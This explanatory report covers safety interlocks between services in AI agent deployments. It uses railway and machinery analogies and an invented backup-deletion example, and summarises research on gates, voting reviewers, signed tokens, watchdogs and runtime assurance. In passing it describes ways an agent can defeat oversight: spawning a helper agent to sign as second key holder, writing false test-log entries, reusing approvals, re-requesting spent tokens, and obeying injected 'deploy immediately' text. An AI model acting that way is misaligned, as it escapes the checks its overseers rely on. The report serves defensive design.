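# Safety interlocks between services in AI deployments

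## What an interlock between services is

A safety interlock is a mechanism that blocks an action unless there is proof that stated conditions hold. Railways have used interlocks since the middle of the nineteenth century to keep trains off wrongly set track, and factories use them to keep people away from moving machinery. The interlock in a microwave oven cuts the power when the door opens.

The idea also applies to software, especially AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a database or a payment system. An agent deployment usually consists of several services, which are separate programs that send one another requests over a network. Its builders can let one service propose an action and have others review, authorise, execute and monitor it, so that no service can cause harm alone. Builders disagree about what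 should do the checking. Some rely on fixed rules outside the model and some on additional AI services, while others doubt that extra checks protect as much as their number suggests.

### The four parts

An interlock has a guarded action, a condition, a means of sensing whether the condition holds, and a lock that prevents the action until the condition is met. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the final draft of the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, defines the device by its purpose, to "prevent the operation of hazardous machine functions under specified conditions". The usual condition is a closed guard, such as the cover over a saw blade. Even this simple condition takes several components to sense. A magnet or a shaped metal tongue on the cover acts on a switch, which signals the cover's position to the machine's controls.

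It helps to distinguish the parts of an interlock because one can fail while the others still work. ISO lists coins, adhesive tape and bits of sheet metal among the everyday objects that people can predictably use to defeat an interlock. If someone tapes a spare magnet to the switch, the lock still works, but the switch no longer senses the cover.

The draft adds that closing and locking a guard must not by itself start the machine. An interlock allows an action, but someone or something else has to start it.

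### Points and signals

At a railway junction, the guarded action is clearing a signal, which lets a train in. The condition concerns the switches, the movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another. *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair* (2023), the part of the Code of Federal Regulations that governs American signalling, allows a power-operated signal to show anything better than "proceed at restricted speed" only when every switch in the route is in its proper position. Restricted speed means slow enough to stop within half the distance the driver can see, and never above 20 miles per hour. The strict check therefore applies to faster movements, where a driver who saw the fault could not stop in time.

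Electrical contacts sense the position of each switch. The points, or the mechanism that locks them, push these contacts open or shut. The signal's control circuit runs through the contacts of every switch in the route, so a single switch in the wrong position breaks the circuit. This locks the signal, because no current can reach it to clear it. Where the contacts connect directly to the points, they must not register "closed" if the points are open by a quarter of an inch or more.

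The US rail regulator's *Signal & Train Control Compliance Manual* requires each switch to have its own contacts in the signal's circuit. Locking inside the lever machine does not satisfy the requirement, which rules out the cheaper design of reading the position of the levers in the signal box. The lever's position is not enough because a stone can hold the switch in place while the lever moves all the way over. Software has many equivalents of the lever's position. For example, a log entry reading "backup completed" records that a program reached a certain line, whereas a successful restore from that backup shows that the data exist.

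Interlocks also depend on sequence and time. The *Signal & Train Control Compliance Manual* describes indication locking, which holds the signal at stop until each switch has finished moving. Once a train has passed the signal, a further lock keeps the switches ahead of it in place. If the signaller puts a cleared signal back to stop, another lock can keep the switches still for a preset interval, since a train already close by may not be able to brake in time. On newer power-operated switches, the Code of Federal Regulations requires that a loss of train detection lasting five seconds or less not release the route. The condition has to hold for as long as the action lasts. A program that checks a condition and acts on the result five minutes later has a weaker interlock than these railway locks, because the condition may have changed in between.

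### One key, two locks

Trapped-key systems do the same job with a key, which can only be in one place at a time. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), an Indian edition of a 2018 ISO specification, describes how they work. For example, a machine behind a door might have a lock on its main power switch, another lock on the door, and one key that fits both.

1. While the machine runs, the key sits in the lock on the power switch and will not come out.
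2. The operator switches off the power, which frees the key to turn.
3. Turning the key drives a bolt that holds the switch in the off position. Only now does the key come out.
4. The operator carries the key to the door and inserts it in the door lock.
5. Turning the key there releases a metal tongue attached to the door.
6. Opening the door pulls the tongue out of the lock, and this traps the key.

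Restarting means going through the steps in reverse. The key stays trapped in the door lock while the door is open, and nobody can restore the power without the key. Having the key proves that the power is off, so the door lock needs no wire to the power switch.

For a machine that takes a while to stop, the basic scheme can include a timed device between the two locks that holds the key for a set period. If a person walks right inside the machine, the door lock can release a second key for them to keep in their pocket, so that a colleague who shuts the door cannot start the machine.

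All of this works only if no second copy of the key is in circulation. The Bureau of Indian Standards therefore requires control over key codes, puts any spare keys under management control, and allows their use only to replace lost or damaged ones. More elaborate keys do not help if two locks accidentally share a code.

The same specification uses an installation mistake to show why an interlock needs its sensing part. An installer fits a door with a plain bolt lock meant for power switches. Somebody opens the door, turns the key to extend the bolt into empty air, and takes the key back to the power switch. The machine can now run with the door open. The key and bolt worked as designed, but nothing in the lock sensed the door. A proper door lock releases the key only once the tongue has returned.

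### Alarms, spares and instructions

An alarm reports a condition but does not prevent the action. If a dashboard shows a red light when the reviewing service goes down but deletions continue, the system has an alarm but no interlock. American signalling rules restrict combining the two functions. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids running signal and locking circuits through an instrument built mainly to display or announce something if its indicator is mounted so that it could disturb the instrument's moving part.

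An interlock stops work when something is missing, whereas a spare takes over when a part fails so that work can continue. The two are easy to confuse in software because both can look like two copies of the reviewer. If approval from either copy is enough, the second copy is a spare, which improves the odds of getting an answer but adds another source of mistaken approvals. If the action needs approval from both, the second copy acts as an interlock because it adds a condition.

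An instruction in a language model's prompt, the text the model receives along with its task, is weaker than an interlock. "Never delete a backup less than 90 days old" makes such a deletion less likely, but the model may not follow it, and if the agent holds the password to the storage system, the system will carry out the deletion. A safeguard is an interlock if another program would refuse the forbidden command even when the model issues it.

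### Failing closed, failing open, and having nowhere safe to stop

Sooner or later, a check gives no valid answer. An interlock that then blocks the action fails closed, and one that lets the action proceed fails open.

Railway signals are wired to fail closed. The Code of Federal Regulations requires safety circuits to follow the "closed circuit principle", under which current flows in normal operation and an interruption puts the equipment in its most restrictive condition. (Confusingly, the system fails closed when the circuit opens.) Train detection, for example, uses a current that runs along the rails to a relay, and the signal can clear only while the current reaches the relay. A train's wheels divert the current, so the relay drops and the signal goes to stop. A broken rail or a dead battery has the same effect.

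This protects against missing answers but much less against false ones. Rust or sand on the rails can insulate the wheels, so the current keeps flowing and the track appears empty even with a train on it. The regulations do not count this as a violation, but they require adequate precautions where railways know such conditions exist.

Failing closed makes sense when blocking puts the system in a safe state, meaning one it can enter and stay in without causing the harm the interlock guards against. A train stopped at a red signal is in a safe state, and so is a machine without power. Which state is safe depends on the harm. If a building loses power, its fire exits should unlock but its vault should stay locked.

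Some systems have no safe state they can reach. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down its engines and wait for a sensor to recover, and a ventilator cannot pause while its software restarts. Engineers give such systems redundant parts so that they keep working when one part fails. Software has milder versions of the problem. A database conversion that stops halfway can leave tables that neither the old program nor the new one can read, so blocking the next step can itself cause damage. A safe state can also become unsafe over time. Keeping every old backup is harmless until the disk fills up and the live database can no longer write to it.

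### Five services and an old backup

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A company keeps nightly copies of its customer database, and storage has become expensive. It has asked an AI agent to reduce the cost, and the agent proposes deleting old backups. Most of them are now useless, but one may be the last good copy from before a fault corrupted the data, and a deletion can't be undone. The proposal must pass through five services before anything is deleted.

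| Service | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer (the AI agent) | The storage bill, the list of backups with their dates, and its task | Request the deletion of one named backup. It has no password for the storage system. |
| Reviewer (a second AI model) | The request, the company's retention policy, the backup catalogue and the log of restore tests, all read-only | Answer "approve" or "refuse", with a reason |
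| Gate (a short conventional program) | The request, the reviewer's answer, the catalogue and the test log | Issue or withhold a signed permission for that one deletion |
| Executor | The permission and the storage system | Delete the backup named in the permission. It alone holds the credentials to do so. |
| Watchdog | The backups actually in storage, the rate of deletions, and whether the other services respond | Stop any of the other four. It cannot approve a deletion or undo one. |

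The guarded action is the deletion. Suppose the company sets three conditions: the backup is more than 90 days old, two newer backups have each passed a restore test, and the reviewer approves. The gate checks these by reading the catalogue, the test log and the reviewer's answer. The lock is that the executor won't delete anything without a permission from the gate, and no other service has the credentials to do so. If the agent is also given those credentials, the lock is gone, even though all five services are still running. There are several competing designs for how the services should pass requests and proofs to one another.

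At any moment, each service is in one of five conditions. For example, the reviewer might normally respond within two seconds, and the gate might wait up to ten.

The reviewer is *working* when it gives a correct answer in time and *slow* when a correct answer takes thirty seconds. For the first ten seconds, the gate cannot distinguish a slow reviewer from a silent one. The approval may also be out of date when it arrives, for instance because one of the two newer backups has since failed its test.

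When the reviewer is *answering wrongly*, it promptly returns a well-formed but mistaken answer, like the track circuit under a rusty rail. Two rates measure these mistakes: the unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful requests that a check lets through, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless ones that it blocks. Failing closed does not prevent an unsafe approval, because the gate has received what looks like a valid answer.

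A *silent* reviewer is still part of the system but gives no answer, for example because it has crashed or the network is down. The gate still requires an answer, so it can detect that none has arrived. An *absent* reviewer is no longer part of the system, either because an engineer removed it or because a new version of the gate went live without the line of code that consults it. The gate then no longer checks for the reviewer's answer, and the deletion goes ahead once the two remaining conditions are met.

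The effect of a service going silent depends on its role. If the proposer or executor goes silent, no backups are deleted, but if the watchdog goes silent, deletions continue without it, with no visible change.

Railways follow a specific procedure when they remove an interlock. If the mechanical locking at a junction is out of service and there is no equivalent electrical protection, the Code of Federal Regulations bars trains until workers have spiked, clamped or blocked every switch in the route so that its lever cannot move it. Trains may then pass at restricted speed until the interlocking is working normally again.

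## How services can be arranged to check one another

The company in the backup example can connect its five services in several ways, and its choice determines which failures can lead to the loss of a backup. Safety engineers compare such designs by their cut sets. A cut set is a minimal set of services whose joint failure lets a harmful action through. If a cut set contains only one service, that service can cause the harm alone.

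Finding the cut sets requires a specific harm, which here is the deletion of the last good copy from before the data became corrupted. That copy meets both of the gate's fixed conditions because it is more than 90 days old and two newer backups have passed their restore tests. Corrupted backups can pass because a restore test shows only that a backup loads. The copy's only protection is a note in the catalogue that it predates the fault, which the reviewer reads and the gate does not. The analysis also assumes that a failed service does whatever damage its position allows, whether the cause is a bug or an attack.

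### A chain of checks

In the simplest arrangement, the agent sends a request to the reviewer, which forwards it to the gate if it approves, and the gate forwards it to the executor. A careless request therefore has to pass two checks.

In a chain like this, each service checks only what it receives from upstream. If the agent asks to delete a worthless backup and a faulty reviewer changes the name before forwarding the request, the gate can't detect the change. A faulty gate can issue a request that the agent never made. The cut sets are {reviewer}, {gate} and {executor}, so the chain can withstand a failure of the agent but not of any of the other three services.

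The company can improve on this by having the gate take the request directly from the agent and only a yes or no from the reviewer. A bad reviewer then does harm only if the agent also requests the wrong deletion, so {reviewer} becomes {proposer, reviewer}. The remaining arrangements all include this change.

Even the plain chain depends on the agent being unable to delete anything itself. This is separation of authority, the rule that no service both judges an action and carries it out. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed architecture for AI agents, requires the part that reasons about actions to be "structurally unable" to execute them. It runs the language model in one process and puts validation and execution in another, following OpenSSH, a remote-login program that splits its privileges similarly. Its claim that a fully compromised agent cannot harm the host machine is too strong, because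 such an agent can still request something harmful that the validation misses. Parallax also keeps judging and acting in the same process, so a single fault there can defeat the protection (a cut set of one).

*Faramesh* (2026) separates proposal, authorisation and execution. It treats proposals as untrusted, requires authorisation to be deterministic and free of side effects, and leaves irreversible effects to execution. Authorisation happens only once the model can no longer influence the request. If the model could still edit the request afterwards, the executed request might differ from the authorised one.

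### Two keys

Two-key authorisation requires approvals from two parties, neither of which can supply the other's. Suppose the gate now requires signatures from both the reviewer and a database engineer. The last good copy is deleted only if the agent requests its deletion and both of them approve, so the set of parties needed to delete it grows from {proposer, reviewer} to {proposer, reviewer, engineer}. The drawback is that deletions stop whenever the engineer is on holiday.

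*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces separation of duties to accounting and notes that NIST, the US standards institute, lists it in its catalogue of security controls. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) describes a financial example, an agent system for submitting trades. The system checks each submitted trade against the investment mandate and clears it if it complies. If the trade breaches the mandate and the request includes an override, the system holds it until someone entitled to grant overrides, other than the submitter, approves it. The evaluation ran without a connected order system, so cleared trades were recorded but not executed.

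The rule that no party may approve its own action needs to be enforced where the action takes effect. *ContextNest* (2026), a system that governs which documents AI agents may use, bars authors from publishing their own document versions, even if they are qualified reviewers. It enforces this in the programming interface that changes a document's status. If only the user interface enforced the rule, someone could write a program to bypass it.

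It can be hard to tell whether two AI agents are really separate parties. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* repeats a warning that agents can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through each other. For example, the backup agent might start a helper agent under a separate account and have it sign as the second key holder. Comparing account names won't catch this, because the names differ even though the same instructions control both agents. The gate needs a fixed list of key holders that the agent cannot extend.

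### Two out of three

A quorum lets an action proceed when a minimum number of reviewers approve. The engineering model for this is Solid State Interlocking (SSI), a computer system that British Rail and two signalling manufacturers developed to replace rooms full of relays. According to Rail Engineer's *Forty years of Solid State Interlocking* (2025), SSI performs every safety-critical function in three separate processing lanes and takes a majority vote on the results. If one processor fails, the system runs on the other two, but it has no majority if they disagree.

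Applied to backups, this means three reviewers and a gate that needs two approvals. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 1% of harmful requests and separately fails to answer 1% of the time, and that these faults are independent. If *p* is the chance that one reviewer goes wrong, at least two of three do so with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The rules then compare as follows:

| Rule | Harmful requests approved | Requests stuck for lack of an answer |
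|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The third reviewer mainly improves availability. Requiring approval from two out of two reviewers is slightly safer than requiring it from two out of three, but it gets stuck about 67 times as often.

Voting relies heavily on the assumption that the services fail independently. *Computer-based interlocking system*, a patent for a railway interlocking with three computers, describes all three as identically programmed. Their vote can overrule a computer with a burnt-out chip, but a mistake in the shared program would cause the same error in all three, and the vote would accept it.

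SSI has a good service record. Rail Engineer reports that 600 SSI interlockings are still in service, and the equipment has averaged ten years between failures, compared with a calculated two and a half. That average measures how rarely the equipment breaks down, not how rarely it clears a signal it should have held at stop.

Designers also have to decide how to handle a split vote. Durmuş and colleagues, in the *Turkish Journal of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences*, compare the options for railways. A majority voter accepts whatever two of three modules agree on. A stricter voter responds to any disagreement by going to the safe state, either for the entire output or only for the disputed items. They conclude that applying the strict rule item by item is safer than a majority vote and keeps more of the railway running than rejecting the entire output. Under the item-by-item rule,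 if the backup agent proposes forty deletions and the reviewers disagree about one, the company would keep that backup and delete the other thirty-nine.

Voting inside an interlocking does not protect the messages between interlockings. When a route crosses from one SSI's area into the next, the two must exchange messages so that each locks its part of the route. Morley (1996), in *Safety Assurance in Interlocking Design*, built a mathematical model of that exchange, including lost and duplicated messages, and found moderately serious flaws in the design. He showed that a simple modification removed them with a negligible loss of performance.

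### Tying an approval to one action at one time

Messages between software services need similar care. If the reviewer's answer is just the word "approved", the agent could ask to delete the backup of 3 March, receive the approval, and attach it to a request to delete the backup of 3 February.

To prevent this, the reviewer signs a hash of the request. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different hash. The gate computes the hash of the request it receives and refuses the request if that hash doesn't match the one the reviewer signed.

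A hash fixes the words of a request but not what they refer to. "Delete the oldest backup" has the same hash every day, although it refers to a different backup after each deletion. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that freezes each call before checking it, by storing every argument either as a value or as a reference to one version of a resource. The later checks read only the stored copy, and the system refuses a call if it can't capture a resource in either form.

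The surrounding facts can change too. After the deletion is approved at 14:00, one of the two newer backups might fail a repeat test at 14:05, before the deletion happens at 14:10. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies the problem in AI agents, and one of its remedies combines the check and the action into a single operation so that nothing can happen in between. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that this and two other remedies together reduced the rate of such flaws from 12% to 8% in executed runs.

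A token can carry the relevant facts. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), the executor acts only on signed tokens that include a hash of the action, a hash of the data behind the decision, the policy version and an expiry time. If the data change, the token becomes invalid. In the backup example, the data hash would cover the two test results, so the failure at 14:05 would invalidate the token before 14:10.

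Tokens should also work only once, but this protection is limited because an agent may be able to get a new token for an action it has already taken. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions and left the outcome uncertain, for example by losing the message that an action had succeeded. The agent proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs, and in 58% of those where the acknowledgement was lost. A gate that records only which tokens it has received will issue a new one each time. The agent could then pay the same invoice twice, though repeating some actions, such as deleting a named backup, is harmless.

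CapLease, a system by Xu and colleagues, keeps a permanent record of each authorisation and identifies it by the action and the user's confirmation. A repeated request leads back to the existing record and gets no new permission. Before the executor acts, it marks the record as "prepared", and only one executor can do this. Xu and colleagues ran 12,000 tests in which they killed and restarted processes, and no action took effect twice as long as the receiving system recognised repeated requests and returned the earlier result. Without that, CapLease still limits how many times an action gets permission to start, but a retry after a crash can repeat its effect. An ordinary server-side ledger with the same records worked equally well, so the protection comes from the records rather than the form of the token.

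### Closing the ring

With signatures, tokens and a lease, the company can turn the chain into a ring. A lease is a permission that lapses unless another service keeps renewing it. A deletion then goes as follows:

1. The agent sends the reviewer and the gate a request that names one backup.
2. The reviewer reads the request, the policy and the catalogue. If it approves, it signs a hash of the request together with the time.
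3. The gate verifies the signature, rejects it if it is more than a few minutes old, and checks its own two conditions.
4. The gate looks at the watchdog's lease, which the watchdog renews every thirty seconds. If the last renewal is over a minute old, the gate issues nothing. Otherwise, it issues a single-use token for that backup.
5. The executor verifies the token, records it as used and deletes the backup. It refuses any request without a valid token.
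6. The watchdog compares the backups in storage with the tokens. If a backup has disappeared without a matching token, it stops the executor and lets the lease lapse.

The lease closes the ring, because deletions now stop when the watchdog goes silent. (The lease also means that the services can end up waiting for one another when they restart.)

Each link checks something fairly narrow. The gate can verify that the reviewer signed a request, but not that the reviewer was right to sign it. The lease shows that the watchdog is running, but a watchdog with a faulty comparison could renew it forever.

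A faulty gate can still cause harm on its own by issuing a token for a deletion that the reviewer never approved. The executor carries out the deletion, and the watchdog raises no alarm because the deletion matches its token. To prevent this, the gate can include the reviewer's signed approval in the token, and the executor can verify that approval as well. A faulty gate can then cause harm only if the reviewer is also faulty.

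The executor is harder to deal with because it holds the credentials. The watchdog detects an unauthorised deletion only after it has happened, and nobody can undo it. The watchdog can still limit the damage by stopping a faulty executor before it deletes every backup, so losing them all would require both services to fail.

| Arrangement | Cut sets for one harmful deletion | Single failures it survives |
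|---|---|---|
| Chain that passes the request along | {reviewer}, {gate}, {executor} | Proposer |
| Two keys | {proposer, reviewer, engineer}, {gate}, {executor} | Proposer or either key holder |
| Two out of three reviewers | {proposer, any two reviewers}, {gate}, {executor} | Proposer or any one reviewer |
| Ring | {proposer, reviewer}, {gate}, {executor} | Proposer, reviewer or watchdog |
| Ring in which the executor also verifies the reviewer's signature | {proposer, reviewer}, {gate, reviewer}, {executor} | Any except the executor |

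Adding reviewers enlarges only the cut set that contains them. {gate} and {executor} remain cut sets, so compromising either service alone would still defeat the interlock. A company worried about a compromised gate therefore gains more protection from the extra signature check than from a third reviewer.

### LogAct

*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe et al., 2026) describes an agent, built by engineers at Meta, that has many of these parts. Its services communicate through a shared log, a durable record in which they can add entries but can't change existing ones. The proposer, called the driver, asks a language model for the next action and writes it to the log as an intention. The reviewers, called voters, read the intention and write their votes. The gate, called the decider, applies the voting rule and writes "commit" or "abort". The executor carries out committed intentions and logs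 the results. Permissions depend on the type of entry, so a voter can write a vote but not a commit.

The executor is the most dangerous service because it runs code written by a language model. LogAct places it in a sandbox with selective access to production systems and no access to the voters or decider, which run under separate identities. A voter may consult a language model but never runs code the model writes. By default, voters can't look at the production systems, since the executor might have left misleading text there.

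Balakrishnan and colleagues define two properties. Consistency means that the production systems are in the state that faithfully carrying out the logged commits would produce. Safety means that no commit breaks the rules an administrator has set. Because voters make mistakes, LogAct guarantees only "Enforced-Safety", which covers the rules as the voters apply them. The design assumes that the log stays available, that the isolation holds, and that the voters and decider fail only by crashing. It makes no assumptions about the user's request, the language model or the production environment, any of which may be hostile.

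If other programs can change the production systems, what a voter found there may no longer be true when the executor acts. The voter should check that the action itself tests the conditions it depends on when it runs. For the backup company, the command would have to be "delete this backup if the two newer ones still count as passed".

The consequences of a mistaken approval depend on what the approved code does. If the code damages only the production systems, the log still records the damage accurately. If it alters the executor, the executor may log false results from then on. The voters and decider are isolated to prevent approved code from reaching them, since it could replace them with versions that approve everything.

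The researchers tested LogAct on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. They used an older model from 2024:

| Set-up | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voters | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 seconds |
| One voter with fixed rules | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 seconds |
| Fixed rules plus a language-model voter | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 seconds |

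The attacks that still succeeded involved no action on the environment, so the voters had nothing to block.

These results probably overstate how well the fixed rules work, because the researchers had a language model write the rules after it had examined the unprotected model's runs on the benchmark. A newer model with no voters resisted every attack and completed 91.8% of the ordinary tasks, though its training data may have included the benchmark.

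Either of the two voters could approve an action, so they also did not form a two-key system. The language-model voter was included to overrule refusals by the fixed rules, which restored most of the lost work but created a second route for an unsafe approval. The cut sets include {proposer, rule voter} and {proposer, language-model voter}, whereas a two-key rule would require all three to fail. The tests also did not cover the separation between proposing and acting, because the driver ran alongside the executor.

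Another experiment used the log for recovery. The researchers stopped a slow agent after it had processed 1,184 of 2,000 folders. A replacement read the log, took about half a minute to find and fix the slow code, and finished the other 816 folders in 0.36 seconds. The decider committed each step automatically, under a policy that requires no votes. The experiment is therefore evidence that the log is useful as a record, but it provides little evidence about the voters.

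### Who checks the gate?

The company could add a second gate to countersign every token. The executor would then have to verify both signatures, and something would have to check that it did. Every additional checker would also need checking. Arranging the services in a ring, so that each checks the next, doesn't solve this because each service checks only part of its neighbour's work.

The usual answer is to stop at one part that is small enough for people to examine completely, which security engineers call the trusted computing base. This is why the gate in the backup example is a short conventional program. It compares a date, looks up two test results and verifies a signature. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, similarly treats the verifier as a trust boundary that must be deterministic, sandboxed and versioned. (Whether the reviewer should also be a fixed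 program is a separate dispute.)

Railway suppliers faced a version of this choice in the 1980s. According to Shook's *Microprocessors in Fail Safe Systems* (1986), European suppliers used redundant processors that cross-checked one another, while North American suppliers built the safety into a single processor. Redundancy still requires some trusted part, because something has to compare the results.

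When a system relies on one small part for safety, an error in that part can cause many unsafe actions. Xu and colleagues measured this by giving the trusted part of their system false information. With accurate information, none of 9,584 test cases led to an unsafe action. When they labelled tools that change things as read-only, 9,302 cases (97%) did. Treating outside text as having the user's authority led to unsafe actions in 94% of cases, compared with 1.5% when the organisation's policy was left out.

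Nobody had tampered with the program in these tests, so the trusted part has to include the data the program reads. For the backup company, that data is the catalogue and the test log. If the agent can write to the test log, it can record two passed tests that never took place, and the gate will accept them.

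## The case for fixed rules outside the model

The gate in the backup example checks two conditions itself and relies on a language model, the reviewer, for the third. Some engineers think nothing important should depend on that third condition. They argue that whatever proposes an action may be mistaken or misled, and so may a second model that reads the same material. They conclude that the deciding check should be ordinary code that persuasive text can't influence, and that every action should have to pass through it.

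Suppose a software agent reads a bug report in which an attacker has hidden the words "deploy immediately". *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) points out that a rule in the agent's prompt is more text in the same window the attacker writes into, so "never deploy without approval" is only an instruction the agent may not follow. A classifier that screens messages for malice judges content, which an attacker can reword. A program that looks up whether an approval exists doesn't read the message, so no wording can make up for a missing approval, even if the request is forged in the chief executive's name.

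Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) put the position most bluntly in *GURU*, writing that an AI may find a safe action, but "it must never decide what counts as safe". GURU is their company's system for engineering simulations and space operations. In it, learned models make proposals, a rules engine checks each consequential proposal against hard limits, and a validated physics calculation or algorithm makes the final decision. They argue that a model's confidence in its answer can't replace such a check, because a model can be confidently wrong under unfamiliar conditions. Their main result is that the share of simulations of unfamiliar aircraft shapes that converged rose from under 1% to 74%. This is evidence that the system is useful, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions the rules stop.

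### Switching while recovery is still possible

The best-known design of this kind, Lui Sha's Simplex architecture (2001), lets a controller that nobody can fully verify run a physical system, as long as simpler parts can take over. This *advanced controller* performs better than the *simple controller* but may fail in ways nobody has foreseen. Engineers have verified that the simple controller keeps the system safe. A *decision module* chooses which of the two runs the system.

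The decision module relies on the idea of a recoverable region, which contains every state from which the simple controller can still prevent harm. This region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car one metre from a wall at motorway speed hasn't hit anything, but its brakes can no longer help. The module therefore has to act before the system leaves the region, and it repeats the same steps many times a second:

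1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out every state the system could reach before the next check if it carries out that command.
3. If the simple controller could recover from all of those states, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over, and it stays in charge until the system is well inside the region again.

Suppose a warehouse cart is moving at 4 metres per second towards a wall 4.5 metres away. The simple controller can only brake, at 2 metres per second squared, so it can still stop the cart in time, using *v*²/2*a* = 16/4 = 4 metres. But the module checks only every tenth of a second, and before the next check the advanced controller could accelerate the cart at up to 1 metre per second squared. At that rate, the cart would travel 0.405 metres and reach 4.1 metres per second. It would then need another 4.2 metres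 to stop, for a total of 4.6 metres, which is more than the 4.5 available. Unless the module can rule out that acceleration by examining the command, it must brake now, even though the cart would stop half a metre before the wall.

The argument relies on the simple controller, the decision module and the numbers they use. It doesn't rely on the advanced controller, so builders can design that however they like. If a wet floor reduces braking to 1 metre per second squared, the cart needs 8 metres to stop and the guarantee no longer holds.

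Grosvenor and colleagues trace the approach, known as runtime assurance, into aircraft flight control and spacecraft. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) mentions a later version, Black-Box Simplex, for controllers whose internals are unavailable, as is usually the case with commercial language models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose models. The paper is a research agenda and leaves open, among other problems, how to write the specifications that such a layer enforces.

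### When an action cannot be undone

Simplex suits systems that move gradually. A bad steering command that lasts a tenth of a second does little damage, and the simple controller can correct it. But deleting a backup takes effect immediately, so no other controller can take over partway through and restore it.

The decision to allow an action has to be complete before the action happens. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper on language-model agents, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) call a scheme that executes an unauthorised plan and corrects it later "an incident-response architecture, not a safety architecture".

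The fallback also changes, from braking the cart to, usually, leaving the backup alone. ADMITBench, which a company and a university wrote to evaluate AI advice in industrial plants, counts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the system lacks authority. It also rejects any proposal that fails even one hard check, however well it does on the rest. The system's authority can narrow during an episode, but the model can't widen it by claiming to need more. ADMITBench is an offline test framework, so it shows how to write such rules but not how well they work in a live plant.

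The recoverable region still suggests a better rule than the gate's age limit. For backups, the region contains every collection of copies from which the company could restore its data to any date it cares about. Before each deletion, the gate would check whether the remaining copies still form such a collection. A disk might also fail the next day, so the gate should require that the company could lose one more copy and still recover. This rule would allow the company to delete one of three good copies from the same week, but would block deletion of the only copy from before the corruption, even if the gate had no way to detect the corruption.

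### A net that keeps count

Most agent tasks involve a sequence of different actions, and whether an action is acceptable depends on what has already happened. Gu and Zhu track this with a Petri net, a model made of places that hold marks and transitions that move them. Each transition stands for an action or event. It can happen only if the marks it needs are present, and it may use them up. Their main example is an agent that releases new software. A cut-down version looks like this:

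| Transition | Marks it uses up | Marks it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Write the patch | Task request | Awaiting tests, awaiting scan |
| Pass the tests | Awaiting tests | Tests passed |
| Pass the security scan | Awaiting scan | Scan passed |
| Human approves | Tests passed, scan passed | Approval |
| Start the rollout | Approval | Rollout in progress |

Suppose the patch has passed its tests, so the net holds "tests passed" and "awaiting scan". The agent reads the hidden instruction and requests the rollout. The request fails because the net has no approval mark. The scan then passes and a human approves, which adds one approval mark. The rollout uses up that mark, so a second request fails. If the net starts with no approval marks, there can never be more rollouts than approvals.

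A database field set to "approved" would give weaker protection, because a program can read it any number of times. Gu and Zhu can also attach a hash of the patch to the mark, which stops the agent from using one patch's approval for another, much as the signed requests in the ring do.

In the full design, a request must pass four checks. An interface must match it to a transition that belongs to the requesting agent, a validator must accept its details, the net must hold the necessary marks, and a supervisor must permit the step. The supervisor handles events that nobody can block, such as a failed test or an incident that freezes all releases.

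To build the supervisor, a program starts with every state the net can reach and removes the forbidden ones. It then removes any state from which an event outside the supervisor's control could lead to a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes. It also removes states from which the task can no longer finish. The supervisor blocks any action that would leave the remaining set, which is the recoverable region worked out for separate steps instead of continuous motion.

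The method exposed a flaw in the release process. Once a rollout starts, the deployment machinery finishes it without further approval. If an incident freezes releases in the meantime, the software still goes live during the freeze, which is the forbidden outcome. Every state with a rollout in progress is therefore unsafe, and a safe supervisor can never let one start. Gu and Zhu fixed this by splitting the rollout into two steps. The first prepares the release, and the second, "publish", makes it live unless the supervisor blocks it. The supervised system could then reach 30 of the 32 possible states, all but the two forbidden ones.

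The backup company could split deletion in the same way. The executor would first move a backup into a holding area, and a second request thirty days later would erase it. If a newer backup failed its test during those thirty days, the gate could refuse the second request. The company would have to store each backup for thirty more days.

Gu and Zhu also simulated attacks on the release agent. Their scripted agent requested an immediate rollout with a probability that they varied from 0 to 50%, and 15% of the time it proposed a legitimate step too early. They ran 10,000 episodes at each setting. The net allowed no unauthorised rollouts and the script finished every task, but the net also refused about 1.5 harmless but premature requests per episode. With a classifier that caught 70% or 90% of injected requests, about 15% of episodes ended in an unauthorised rollout even without an attack,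 because the classifier did not block legitimate steps proposed too early.

The test shows what each design does once an agent has gone wrong, but a script can't show how often a real model would go wrong. The script also continued after each refusal, whereas a real agent might give up.

Even when the agent persists after a refusal, each retry takes another call to the model. A supervisor that refuses as little as possible at each step can cause more refusals overall than a stricter one. Suppose that when the agent has run the tests but not the scan, 90% of its requests are for a premature rollout. The least restrictive safe supervisor then causes about 4.4 extra refusals per run. A stricter one that requires the scan before the tests causes about 1.2, because the agent never reaches the point where it has run only the tests. These figures assume that the agent makes the same mix of requests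 after a refusal as before, but the safety of the net does not depend on that assumption.

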